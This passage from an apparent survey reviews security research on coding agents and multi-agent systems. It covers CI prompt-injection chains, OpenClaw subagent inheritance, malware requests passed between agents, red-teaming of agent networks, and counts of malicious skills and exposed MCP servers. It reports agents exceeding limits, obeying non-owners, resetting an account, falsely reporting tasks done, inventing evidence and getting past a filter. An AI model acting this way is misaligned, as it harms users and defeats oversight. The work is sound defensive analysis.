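OpenAI had two protections that Cline lacked. A sandbox restricted the agent's access to files, processes and the network, and the tokens that Worty and Madder needed were not in the agent's environment. But the tokens were in the memory of the program running the job, and the agent could read that memory through a channel the sandbox left open.

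The other protection was that OpenAI used trusted publishing and, unlike Cline, had left no long-lived token active. An attacker would have had to make OpenAI's pipeline publish the package. The route that Worty and Madder describe for doing this depended partly on a maintainer reacting to a fake release as expected. Trusted publishing therefore made the attack harder, but npm would still have accepted a release from a pipeline that an outsider had taken over.

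Worty and Madder write that they gained control over publishing the real package. The Russian news site SecurityLab describes a narrower result, which fits the evidence better. Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment but did not publish a malicious version. Its sandbox escape also relied on a mode that lets Codex write in its workspace, while OpenAI's public workflow used the read-only mode. Each step may well be real, but nobody has shown the full attack working against the configuration OpenAI used.

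OpenAI treated the report as a flaw in its own repository, and Codex users did not have to install anything. It corrected the workflow and replaced the agent with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands, which is enough to label an issue. It let Depi publish the findings and paid an initial bounty of $1,000. The final amount was still under review in mid-November.

GitHub had by then weakened the cache step that both chains share. As GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains, some events can be triggered by people without write access, and jobs started by those events could once change the default branch's cache. Since June 2026 such jobs can only read it. According to SecurityLab, whether the cache step in the Codex chain still works now depends on the workflow's permissions. The fix does not require a model to recognise an attack,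 and it protects projects even if their maintainers don't know about such attacks.

### Flaw or user's responsibility

Vendors have an argument for declining some of these reports, since a coding agent is meant to follow a project's instructions and run its code. Anyone who can edit an ordinary programming tool's start-up files can also run commands as its user, and that is not normally a flaw in the tool. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before using the configuration in it. Elad Meged of Novee Security, whose talk Arent summarises, regards prompt injection as a property of the interface between model and outside text rather than a bug, and points out that Anthropic's documentation warns users about it. Even Forever, which had reason to present its discovery as a product flaw, writes that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch".

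The Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that reports flaws to vendors, reported a Codex vulnerability in February 2026. The vendor rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty. The programme replied that it didn't want a reward and asked when the flaw would be fixed. The vendor then said the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The programme published its advisory on 28 April without a fix, and the only protection it could recommend was to restrict use of the product.

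However, a user deciding whether to trust a folder can judge only what is in it at the time. In Kaplan's tests the dangerous settings arrived later, from another agent, and the Downloads folder changes whenever a browser saves a file there. The trust prompt also doesn't protect against instructions in other files. The Hacker News (2026) reports a test in which agents were asked to check a project's security. They read its README, an ordinary description file, and followed its recommendation to run the attacker's program, without any trust prompt or approval request appearing.

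Vendors have also chosen to fix flaws of this kind. In August 2025, OpenAI stopped a project's files from redirecting Codex to settings inside the project, 13 days after Check Point Research reported the flaw. Anthropic released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, according to The Hacker News. If one vendor gives the Windows folder flaw a CVE number while another offers a documentation update, then whether a flaw is labeled a vulnerability depends a good deal on which vendor receives the report.

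Leaving the problem to users gives them a lot of work. NVIDIA's advice on planted AGENTS.md files includes pinning the exact version of every dependency, watching for unexpected file changes, protecting the instruction file with security software, and scanning models for vulnerability to prompt injection. A large company might do all this, but a developer working alone probably won't.

The two sides are partly talking about different failures. No vendor can yet promise that a model will always recognise a planted instruction, so calling each successful injection a bug would not get it fixed. But ordinary code can control who may write a settings file and what a job started by a stranger may change, so the vendors' argument is much weaker there. Defaults also matter, but only while people keep them. For the labelling job, OpenAI's own engineers had switched off the rule that limits who can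 start Codex, so a warning in the documentation is unlikely to be enough for everybody else.

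## Experiments on what a new agent inherits and whom it trusts

Most of the flaws just described let an outsider take control of an agent. In a May 2026 study, Cai and colleagues assumed this had already happened and asked how far the harm spreads when the agent creates others. In their scenario, the attacker can only put text where one agent will read it, such as in a chat group the agent manages. The machine itself is not compromised. The user asks only for ordinary work but can't check every message the agents exchange.

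### A tree of agents and three rules

Their model is a tree with a main agent, *a*₀, at the root. Every other agent has one parent, the agent that created it. Each agent *a* has a role, such as planning or checking, and a set of capabilities κ(*a*). These include *spawn* (creating agents), *kill* (stopping them), giving them tasks and talking to the user. Some subagents are session-based and hold a conversation over many turns. Others are task-oriented and keep nothing after they finish one piece of work and report back.

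A sound system obeys three rules, which Cai and colleagues call invariants. One limits who may stop whom. If *Links* is the set of all parent-child pairs, the rule is:

Terminate(*a*, *b*) ⇒ *kill* ∈ κ(*a*), and either (*a*, *b*) ∈ *Links* or *a* = *a*₀.

Under the formula, an agent may stop only its own children, while the main agent may stop any agent. The explanation beside the formula is less strict and lets a parent stop any of its descendants. The difference matters if an agent in the middle of the tree stops a child that has subagents of its own. Under the formula, only the main agent could then stop those subagents. Reid and colleagues warned about subagents that keep running in this way.

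The memory rule depends on how the parent created the child. Let *m*(*a*) be everything in the parent's memory and σ(*a*, *b*) the part the parent chose to pass on.

| The child should inherit | What the child may see |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*) |
| A selected part | *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*) |
| Nothing | *m*(*b*) = ∅ |

This rule makes sense only when a child is created, because a child that later reads a new file will have information its parent doesn't. The remaining rule, Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)), limits each subagent to the resources its role permits.

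### Four failures in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw in an isolated container and connected it to a private chat server. They describe the installation as stock, although they had turned on command-line access, which made the agents more powerful. The tests produced four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Rule it breaks | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Memory | The main agent had been told to read out a certain file whenever it saw a keyword. A subagent created to tell jokes about history did the same |
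| No limit on resources | Resources | A subagent whose assignment had nothing to do with running commands ran a disguised program and set it to start at login |
| Stale memory | Memory, extended over time | The main agent recorded that a shared file was safe. A subagent changed the file, and the record stayed as it was |
| Stopping a sibling | Termination | A subagent that reported the bitcoin price stopped another that was tracking it, because a message in its chat told it to |

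The joke-telling subagent provides the clearest evidence about inheritance. Nobody had mentioned the file to it, so the instruction can only have come from its parent. If every new agent gets a full copy of its parent's memory, a single injection into the main agent reaches every agent created afterwards, including those created by its subagents. Task-oriented subagents are safer because they get the planted text only if it is in the part of the context that the parent passes on.

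A child's copy of its parent's memory also goes out of date. If the parent's memory contains planted text when it creates the child, deleting that text from the parent later doesn't remove it from the child. A user's later correction to the parent also fails to reach the child, so the child may keep following an instruction that the user has withdrawn. The test of this failure is less convincing than the argument, because it used a shared file rather than a copied memory. Any two programs that use the same file without a lock can fail like this, whether or not one created the other.

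The disguised program started by itself after the next login, so the subagent had made a lasting change to the machine. This breaks the resource rule but isn't escalation, because the researchers had given the whole installation command-line access. The sibling test is closer to escalation, because one subagent could end the other's work even though neither was the other's parent. An attacker could use this against an agent that monitors the others.

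These tests show that OpenClaw allowed each failure in the version and configuration tested. How often the failures would occur is unknown, because the number of attempts is not reported for any of the tests.

### Is the harness or the model at fault?

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The same failures occurred with all five. They conclude that the fault lies in the harness and that replacing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

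This is convincing for memory inheritance, because OpenClaw copies the parent's context before the new agent's model reads anything, so no choice of model could prevent the copying. It is less convincing for the other tests, where a model could have refused. The researchers disguised their program because the model vendor's safeguards interfered with it, which suggests that those safeguards do stop some attacks. Stopping the bitcoin reporter's sibling also required the reporter to comply with the request. A better model might therefore make some of these attacks rarer, but the harness would still permit them whenever the model complied.

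Two other open-source harnesses, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better in some respects. Both create only task-oriented subagents and start them with a prompt for their role instead of a full copy of the parent's context. The sibling attack doesn't apply to them, and planted text spreads less easily. But neither harness ties a subagent's tools to its role, and corrections still don't reach a subagent that is already running. Hermes asks the user before it runs commands containing certain keywords, which leaves the decision to someone who may not understand the command. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to missing features, not deliberate protection, and think each new feature could bring the failures back.

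Commercial coding agents handle inheritance in yet another way. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in the autumn. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could. No subagent gained write access that its parent lacked, but one that only needed to read could still write wherever its parent could, which breaks the resource rule.

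*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the open-source agent OpenCode passes a parent agent's prohibitions to its subagents, but not its permissions. The subagents also can't start agents of their own unless someone turns this on. In Claude Code, leaving out a subagent's tool list grants it broad access. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that the program silently ignores misspelled fields, so a typo in the field's name could have the same effect.

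### Defences on paper

Cai and colleagues propose a central registry to address the resource and termination failures. When a parent creates a child, it would register the child's capabilities and the tools its role needs. The parent could register only what it has itself, a restriction called attenuation. Nobody could change the entry afterwards, and the harness would check every tool call against it. A subagent could stop only its own children.

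They prove that under this scheme Access(*b*) stays within the registered set. The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that every action goes through the check, so the guarantee's practical value depends on how much one permitted action can do. In the OpenClaw test, the registry would have refused the subagent a shell because its role didn't need one. But coding subagents usually need a shell, and a registry that records only "shell: yes" would let them run almost anything. The two conditions on registration can also conflict. If a role requires a tool that the parent lacks, the harness must either refuse to create the child or create one that can't do its job.

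To limit what a child inherits, the parent's memory would be divided into labelled segments, and the child would receive only those its role is cleared to see. In the joke-telling example, the keyword instruction would carry a label restricting it to the main agent's own task. The labels have to be assigned correctly when the text arrives, a problem Cai and colleagues leave to future work. It may be the hardest part, because planted text isn't marked as dangerous.

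For stale memory, the researchers propose a log of changes that agents could add to but not rewrite. Before acting on an item, a child agent would check whether the parent had since withdrawn it. Because a model might skip this check, they also suggest a stronger version in which the harness blocks any action based on an outdated item. The log would not show whether a change came from the user or an attacker.

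Cai and colleagues explain how a matching defence would have stopped each of their four attacks, but they report no working versions or measurements, so the defences' effect on ordinary work is also unknown. The harness described in *L3M* (2026) implements one of the ideas by refusing to grant a child agent wider permissions than its parent has.

### Would a model do for an agent what it refuses a person?

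After an agent inherits its initial setup, it also receives requests, often from other agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware on a test machine when the request came from a person, from a document the agent looked up, or from another agent. The models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all date from late 2024 or 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

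The researchers sent each model six versions of the request through each route, trying each version up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once.

| Where the request came from | Models that complied at least once | Share of model-and-version combinations in which the model complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| A document | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
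| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

All 18 models in this study obeyed another agent, which is the finding people often cite, but 17 of them had also obeyed a person at least once. The exception, Llama 4, refused the person every time and then carried out the request for an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted the document but obeyed both a person and an agent.

Comparing each version of the request separately shows a larger difference. In 22 of the 108 combinations of model and version, the model refused the person and obeyed the agent, while in 14 it did the reverse. The gap was widest among the more cautious models. Claude Opus 4 complied with two of the six versions when they came from a person and five when they came from an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with one from a person and four from an agent. Several models had obeyed the person nearly every time, so they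 could hardly comply more often with an agent, and some were slightly more cautious with one.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to requests from other agents. Their design can't quite establish this, because the requests differed in more than their sender. The person's message contained wording meant to pressure the model, which a well-trained model may treat as a warning sign, while the calling agent passed on only the command. The called agent's standing instructions also said that other agents would invoke it to carry out operations. A cleaner experiment would have kept the text and setting identical and changed only the stated sender.

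In a small test of a defence, the researchers gave three of the models a single tool for checking network connections instead of a full terminal. Requests from a person or a document still succeeded, but requests sent through another agent failed, because the called agent extracted the network address it needed and ignored the rest. When the single tool was one that could start other programs, all three models carried out the attack again, so the number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how limited it is.

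Later studies have asked related questions without repeating this test. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave six frontier models an adviser that sometimes tried to mislead them, in three settings where the models had to act. The bad advice worked on all six. Yet the models could judge the adviser's intentions accurately when asked about them directly. They seem not to have used this judgement when deciding what to do. One remedy the researchers tried was a harness that makes the model assess the adviser before it acts.

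*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied how much agents were supposed to trust each other. Across 1,488 interaction chains, agents exposed more information they should have withheld as the level of trust rose, though in some scenarios they exposed none at any level. This suggests that an agent's behaviour can depend on the trust written into a system's design as well as on the model's training.

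### Agents among strangers on a live server

These experiments used prepared requests, but in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents around the clock in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, storage that lasted between conversations, and access to email and chat. The agents also had an unrestricted shell and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

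In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret from its owner. Ash let slip that the secret existed, and the researcher pressed Ash to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, asked the researcher twice for approval, and then reset it. Ash lost access to its mail, and nobody had reliably checked that the secret was gone.

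Ash rightly asked for confirmation before a destructive step, but it asked the wrong person. An approval rule helps only if the harness specifies who may approve. Shapira and colleagues also report agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, accepted false identities, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise, so a parent agent that relies on such a report may build on work that was never done.

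The study looked for single, concrete failures and doesn't estimate how often they happen. The researchers had also set aside OpenClaw's security advice that the agents aren't meant for several users and that strangers shouldn't be able to message them directly. But the agents rarely used the features that let them act on their own, and usually asked a human for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently.

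### When nobody can tell who asked

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a larger group of more than 100 agents on an internal platform, each working for a human user. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. They posted in forums, exchanged private messages and traded goods, and had weeks of history before the tests.

In one test, an attacker sent a single message asking an agent to reveal its user's private wallet data and to pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received the request and complied. The message then circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' users paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached the platform's action limits.

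Another test shows how an instruction's origin can be lost between agents. The attacker asked one agent to befriend a second and find out about its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, and over five messages the second agent revealed its user's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. To the second agent, the request seemed to come from a helpful colleague, and nothing in the conversation pointed to the attacker. The first agent's owner didn't know their agent had taken part.

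Coding agents face the same problem when one assigns work to another. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that text passed between agents can lose the record of its source, so that a model mistakes it for what the user wants. Recording only the last sender is therefore not enough. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) goes further, requiring every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The user may also give some authority to outside material, for example by asking an agent to follow a recipe, and actions within the scope of that request would count as authorised.

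Asking other agents for confirmation may not help if the attacker controls them too. Microsoft Research created three fake agents with official-sounding names. Each told a victim about the same invented audit and cited the other two as witnesses. Many victims complied. One added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, a configuration change that could affect everything it did afterwards. Some agents refused, and one replied that agreement among several agents did not prove their authority.

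In another test, the attacker got one respected agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour, and had a few others support the post. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. Reputation was supposed to help agents decide whom to trust, but the attacker exploited it by deceiving a respected agent.

Microsoft Research also saw signs of resistance. One agent, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting private data, began warning others about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the platform's top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted the norms before being attacked. But the warnings spread through the same posts and votes as the false accusation had, so agents that learn caution from each other could presumably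 also learn to trust an attacker. Microsoft Research gives no figures for how far attacks declined and calls defence an open challenge.

Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in the larger network. The model and the setting both differed, so either or both could explain the different results.

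### Users, mixed vendors and company controls

Few of these tests included an ordinary user. Cai and colleagues and Lupinacci and colleagues used invented tasks, and the people in *Agents of Chaos* were researchers trying to cause trouble. A real developer might notice a subagent behaving oddly and stop it, or might approve the request without reading it, as people with many prompts to answer tend to do. The value of protections such as Hermes's confirmation prompt can't be judged without watching real people use them.

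The experiments also didn't test combinations of agents from different vendors. Cai and colleagues changed the model but kept the same harness, and all of Microsoft Research's agents used OpenAI models. When a Claude Code agent starts Codex, protections in one company's harness may not carry over to the other's. For example, Claude Code puts a warning header on reports from its own subagents, but output from a Codex process started in the shell would arrive as ordinary command output. On the other hand, agents from different vendors may be less likely to make the same mistake, which could make one a better check on another.

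A well-run company would also have controls that most of these laboratories left out or switched off. It could run agents under separate accounts, lock their settings, keep credentials out of their reach and limit who may message them. Reid and colleagues add that authorisation checks are especially important after a handoff, a delay or a retry, because the situation may have changed since the first approval. Microsoft Research's platform did have some limits, and its cap on actions eventually stopped the spreading message. It is hard to tell which controls would have stopped it sooner without testing the same attack against different ones.

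Most of the tests also counted only harmful requests, so an agent that refused everything another agent asked would get a perfect score but be useless as a subagent. *Under the Influence* is an exception, because its adviser sometimes gave good advice and the researchers checked whether the models benefited from it. A defence for coding agents also needs to be tested on enough legitimate delegation to show how much of that work the defence blocks.

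## Audits and counts of agent permissions in use

Incidents, disclosed flaws and experiments show what can go wrong, but only counts over large samples can show how common the dangerous conditions are. Published counts are easy to misread because they measure different things. A configuration is exposed if outsiders' text or code can reach something powerful through it. It is exploitable if someone has also checked that nothing blocks the route. It is exploited if an attacker has used it, and exploited configurations are the hardest to count.

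### CI jobs that pass strangers' text to a model

Public GitHub workflows have been studied most thoroughly. For *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that used a ready-made AI component, from 10,792 repositories. Their program traced whether text that strangers can write, such as an issue's title, could reach a model and then affect what the job did. It found such a route in 881 workflows (6.6%). In 362 of these, a check, usually on who had started the job, kept strangers out. They reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable (3.7% of the sample).

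They reached this judgement by analysing the workflows without attacking the projects, so a missing secret or a job that always fails could still stop a real attack. But in 24 of the 26 replies received, the maintainers accepted or fixed the problem.

Of the 496 exploitable workflows, 391 could change something on GitHub, though this count includes minor changes such as adding a label, and 307 could run shell commands or other tools. Wang and colleagues don't give these figures for the whole sample, so they don't show what share of all workflows with agents have write access or secrets. Most of the 496 don't run an agent. In 393, the job sends text to a model through GitHub's ai-inference component, and a later script acts on the answer.

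The rates differ greatly between components (the percentages here divide one of the study's counts by another):

| Component | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Option to restrict who can start it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 (0.2%) | Yes |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 (2.8%) | Yes |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 (8.8%) | No |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 (12.7%) | No |
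| ai-inference | 795 | 393 (49.4%) | No |

These components serve different purposes, so the option to restrict users may not explain the whole difference. But Cline and OpenAI both opened their jobs to strangers by overriding this kind of restriction. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI components that Wang and colleagues examined offered the option to restrict users.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 prompt-injection attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. One account made 11 of them by planting the same bait in its own repositories. More than half addressed an agent that the project itself ran, and 19 were attempts to steal credentials.

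These 43 are attempts, and nobody knows how many succeeded. When the researchers replayed them against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The search also excluded visible instructions, so it would have missed the January issue on Cline's repository, which had its instruction in the title.

Both researchers work for Radware, a security company that benefits if the threat looks large, but they discarded most of what their own software flagged. A model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. Another 11 attacks came from items the model had labelled as something milder, bringing the total to 43. The model's count was more than 20 times that total.

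### MCP servers and their credentials

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest available count of MCP servers that rely on stored, long-lived credentials in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find candidates, then contacted each one to confirm that it was an MCP server. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 29% required a fixed token or API key, 41% required no login, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant a client limited access.

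These figures describe how a client logs in to the server. They don't show what credentials the server stores for the services it connects to, so the 29% is not the share of servers that rely on stored keys. A server that requires no login could still store a powerful key.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one let anyone read more than 5,000 customer records. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw. They had started with 2,428 servers and excluded those that they couldn't test or that duplicated others, so the result may not hold for the rest.

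*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 92% of the 414 internet-facing servers it audited lacked OAuth, compared with 70% in the larger study. Across a pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that offered command execution without a login. They relied at least partly on the tools' names and descriptions, so the count measures apparent exposure. Neither study covers servers that run only on developers' own machines.

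### Skills and configuration files

Skills can include scripts as well as instructions. Estimates of the share that are dangerous range from 0.16% to 26%, mainly because researchers looked for different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched for insecure patterns, and *SkillProbe* (2026) gives that paper's main result as 26.1%. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored instruction files by how dangerous they looked. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) ran suspicious skills in a monitored environment with decoy credentials and counted those that misbehaved. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues recorded what each skill could do and, separately, whether it seemed malicious.

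| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | At least one insecure pattern | 26.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills, July and August 2026 | Signs that the skill can run shell commands | 50% |
| Pandey and colleagues | The same | Signs that it can read credentials | 13% |
| Pandey and colleagues | The same | A verdict of suspicious or malicious | About 5% |
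| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 skills, instruction files only | A score above the threshold | 1.75% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour when run | 0.16% (157 skills) |

The 50% and 13% figures measure exposure, and many useful skills need a shell. An insecure pattern is closer to an exploitable flaw, but nobody tested each one. The 157 skills behaved maliciously, but this doesn't show how many users they harmed. The researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that already looked suspicious, so they would have missed malicious skills that looked innocent. Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular and the unused skills, and they don't present their shares as rates for whole marketplaces.

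*Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills and found large differences in what they flagged. *SkillsMetric* examined the skills with the highest scores and found that most were legitimate security tools. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes another common false alarm, in which a scanner flags a skill for reading its own API key to call its own service.

The most alarming share comes from Cisco, which sells security products. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), the company found more than 800 malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub, about a fifth of all skills there. The total is plausible, since *MalSkillBench* (2026) later collected 703 from the same marketplace. But most of those came from a few large campaigns. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 cases by hand, notes that attackers republish the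 same skill under new names. A few attackers can therefore quickly raise the malicious share of listings, even if few users install those skills.

A skill's author can list tools that the skill may use. Pandey and colleagues point out that in at least one major agent, this list removes the approval prompts for those tools, so installing a skill can loosen the agent's limits. Of the 6,061 skills whose settings they could read, 770 had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. In 86% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, the attack depended on the user or the agent following an instruction to install a fake prerequisite first.

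All of these studies count skills, not whole plugins, which can also include hooks and MCP servers.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public repositories and found that under 1% declared permission limits, compared with 33% of CI workflows. The figure for configuration files rests on 31 confirmed cases and a method of reading the files that Madatha calls fragile. Many of the files, such as AGENTS.md, also have no syntax for permissions, so the lack of a declaration is weak evidence of what the agent may do. A firmer result is that about 10% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and an unsafe file could spread in the same way.

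Even when people write limits, the limits may not hold. Rashidi describes the tool ShellSieve, whose developers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. They had a model propose ways around each list and ran the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. These figures come from running the bypasses, unlike most of the figures for skills.

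### Agents that installed code under unclaimed names

Most of these counts describe what a configuration permits, but the August 2026 experiment recorded coding agents actually installing code inside large companies. Ars Technica reported the experiment on 27 August in *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026), which Schneier quoted in September. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, identifies the researcher as Alon Hertz.

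Hertz checked 6,214 working domains of Fortune 500 companies, big technology firms and defence contractors. He found 8,265 files, of which 120 (1.5%) named unregistered packages or domains. Those 120 files contained 227 install commands. These figures measure exposure at large organisations, which may not be typical of the web.

Hertz then registered a handful of the names himself and showed that some of these commands were exploitable. The headline is slightly misleading, because the code had an owner by the time the agents installed it. The few dozen responses came from his own harmless packages, so they show where an attacker could have got in but don't count actual victims.

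Aikido, which sells protection against malicious packages, ran a similar test. It registered 14 package names that instructions mentioned but nobody had published, and about six months later they had been downloaded 121,539 times. Those downloads could have come from people, automated builds or agents. Hertz's packages recorded which program had started each installation, so his few dozen responses are better evidence about agents than Aikido's total.

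### Tracing authority to a person and narrowing it

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assessed whether authority stays traceable when one agent delegates to another, which none of these counts measures. They examined three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation specification. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and checked which of eight requirements each system meets by default.

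| Requirement | Fully met by | Partly met by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace authority back to a human grant | None | MCP |
| Narrow authority at each delegation, never widen it | None | None |
| Make a credential useless to anyone who steals it | None | MCP |
| Issue credentials that expire quickly | MCP | |
| Replace keys automatically | None | MCP |
| Make a revocation take effect promptly | None | MCP |
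| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | None | None |
| Decide permissions outside the model | None | MCP |

MCP's partial mark for tracing is too high, because according to the paper's text, the specification has no way to record delegation between agents. MCP also has different ratings on three of the eight requirements in a second table in the same paper, so the finer distinctions are not very reliable.

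The zeros for the three frameworks are more convincing, but they apply to the frameworks' defaults. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model and inspected the code of the other two. They acknowledge that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can add the missing controls. Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph in an independent audit.

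The results may not apply to coding agents. Dantuluri and Sundi did not test Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw, and Li and colleagues found that subagents in Claude Code and Codex gained no write access that their parents lacked. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product meant to meet the same eight requirements, so they have a reason to choose requirements that existing systems fail.

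Academic research doesn't fill the gap. Rashidi's July 2026 survey sorted 39 papers on execution security into 17 categories. Only two papers were mainly about identity and delegating credentials, and one was about packaging skills and plugins. Six tested whether agents could escape their limits or would run risky code.

The survey probably understates the amount of work on delegation. Rashidi's listed search terms included "sandbox" and "access control" but not "delegation" or "identity", though he added terms as he went. Each paper could also belong to only one category, so SEAgent, a system designed to stop privilege escalation between agents, counted under access control. Even so, researchers' knowledge of chains of agents comes from a handful of papers.

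### How often agents direct or install other agents

Besides attacks, Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden messages that projects had written for their own agents or agent tools. In 1,084 of them, agents were coordinating with other agents, for example by claiming a task so that no other agent would start it. In new issues and pull requests, the number of messages to a project's own agents rose from 35 in June 2026 to 297 in September.

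Anyone who can comment could type a similar message. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check, which are the ones an attacker would have most reason to forge. They did not check whether the programs reading these messages verify the author, so forged messages might not work. They saw no attack that copied a project's real messages.

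No published figure shows how often agents install other agents. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* lists 10.9 million weekly npm downloads for Codex and 8.2 million for Claude Code, but states that these don't represent active users. The counts also don't show whether a person, a build job or another agent started the installation. Measuring that would require the kind of record Hertz's packages made, but for ordinary installations of coding agents.

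## Proposals for limiting the authority passed to a new agent

None of the four systems that Dantuluri and Sundi audited fully narrows authority at each delegation (attenuation), although engineers have had ways to do this for more than a decade. One approach builds the limit into the credential, so that a new agent cannot use the credential for anything beyond that limit. Another relies on a service to enforce the limit by checking every request against a record of who has delegated what to whom.

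### A token that its holder can only narrow

If an agent has an ordinary access token for all of a developer's repositories and a second agent needs to read just one, the first has to pass on the whole token or ask the code host for a narrower one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from a keyed hash, a function H(key, text) that turns a key and a text into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string easily, but it is practically impossible to compute the string without the key or to recover the key from the string.

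Suppose a developer has two repositories, *shop* and *blog*. The developer wants an agent to work on *shop*, and that agent installs another one that only needs to read the code. The code host has a secret key K and creates a macaroon with a random identifier n:

| Holder | Caveats | Signature | What the holder can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | None | s₀ = H(K, n) | Read and write *shop* and *blog* |
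| Agent | repository = shop | s₁ = H(s₀, "repository = shop") | Read and write *shop* |
| Installed agent | repository = shop; operation = read | s₂ = H(s₁, "operation = read") | Read *shop* |

To narrow the macaroon, the developer hashes the new caveat with the macaroon's signature, s₀, as the key, producing a new signature, s₁. The agent gets the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. It narrows its own macaroon for the installed agent in the same way.

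When the installed agent asks to read a file, it sends n, both caveats and the signature s₂. The host starts from K, computes s₀, s₁ and s₂ in turn, and compares its s₂ with the one it received. If they match, the host checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

The installed agent cannot remove "operation = read", because the shorter list would need the signature s₁, and computing s₁ from s₂ would require reversing the hash. It also cannot change "read" to "write", because computing the new signature would require s₁ as the key. It can add the caveat "operation = write", but the host requires all caveats to hold, and no request is both a read and a write.

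This guarantees only that the installed agent gets no more authority than the installing agent had. The installing agent doesn't have to add the second caveat, and if it is following planted instructions, it may well pass on its own macaroon unchanged. Even then, the installed agent could not access *blog*, because the developer's caveat would still be in the list.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a forum that lets a user read one item in a storage service only if a separate login service confirms the user is "bob". The storage service needs no relationship with the login service. A developer could similarly let an agent push code only if a separate service asks the developer to approve each push and confirms the approval.

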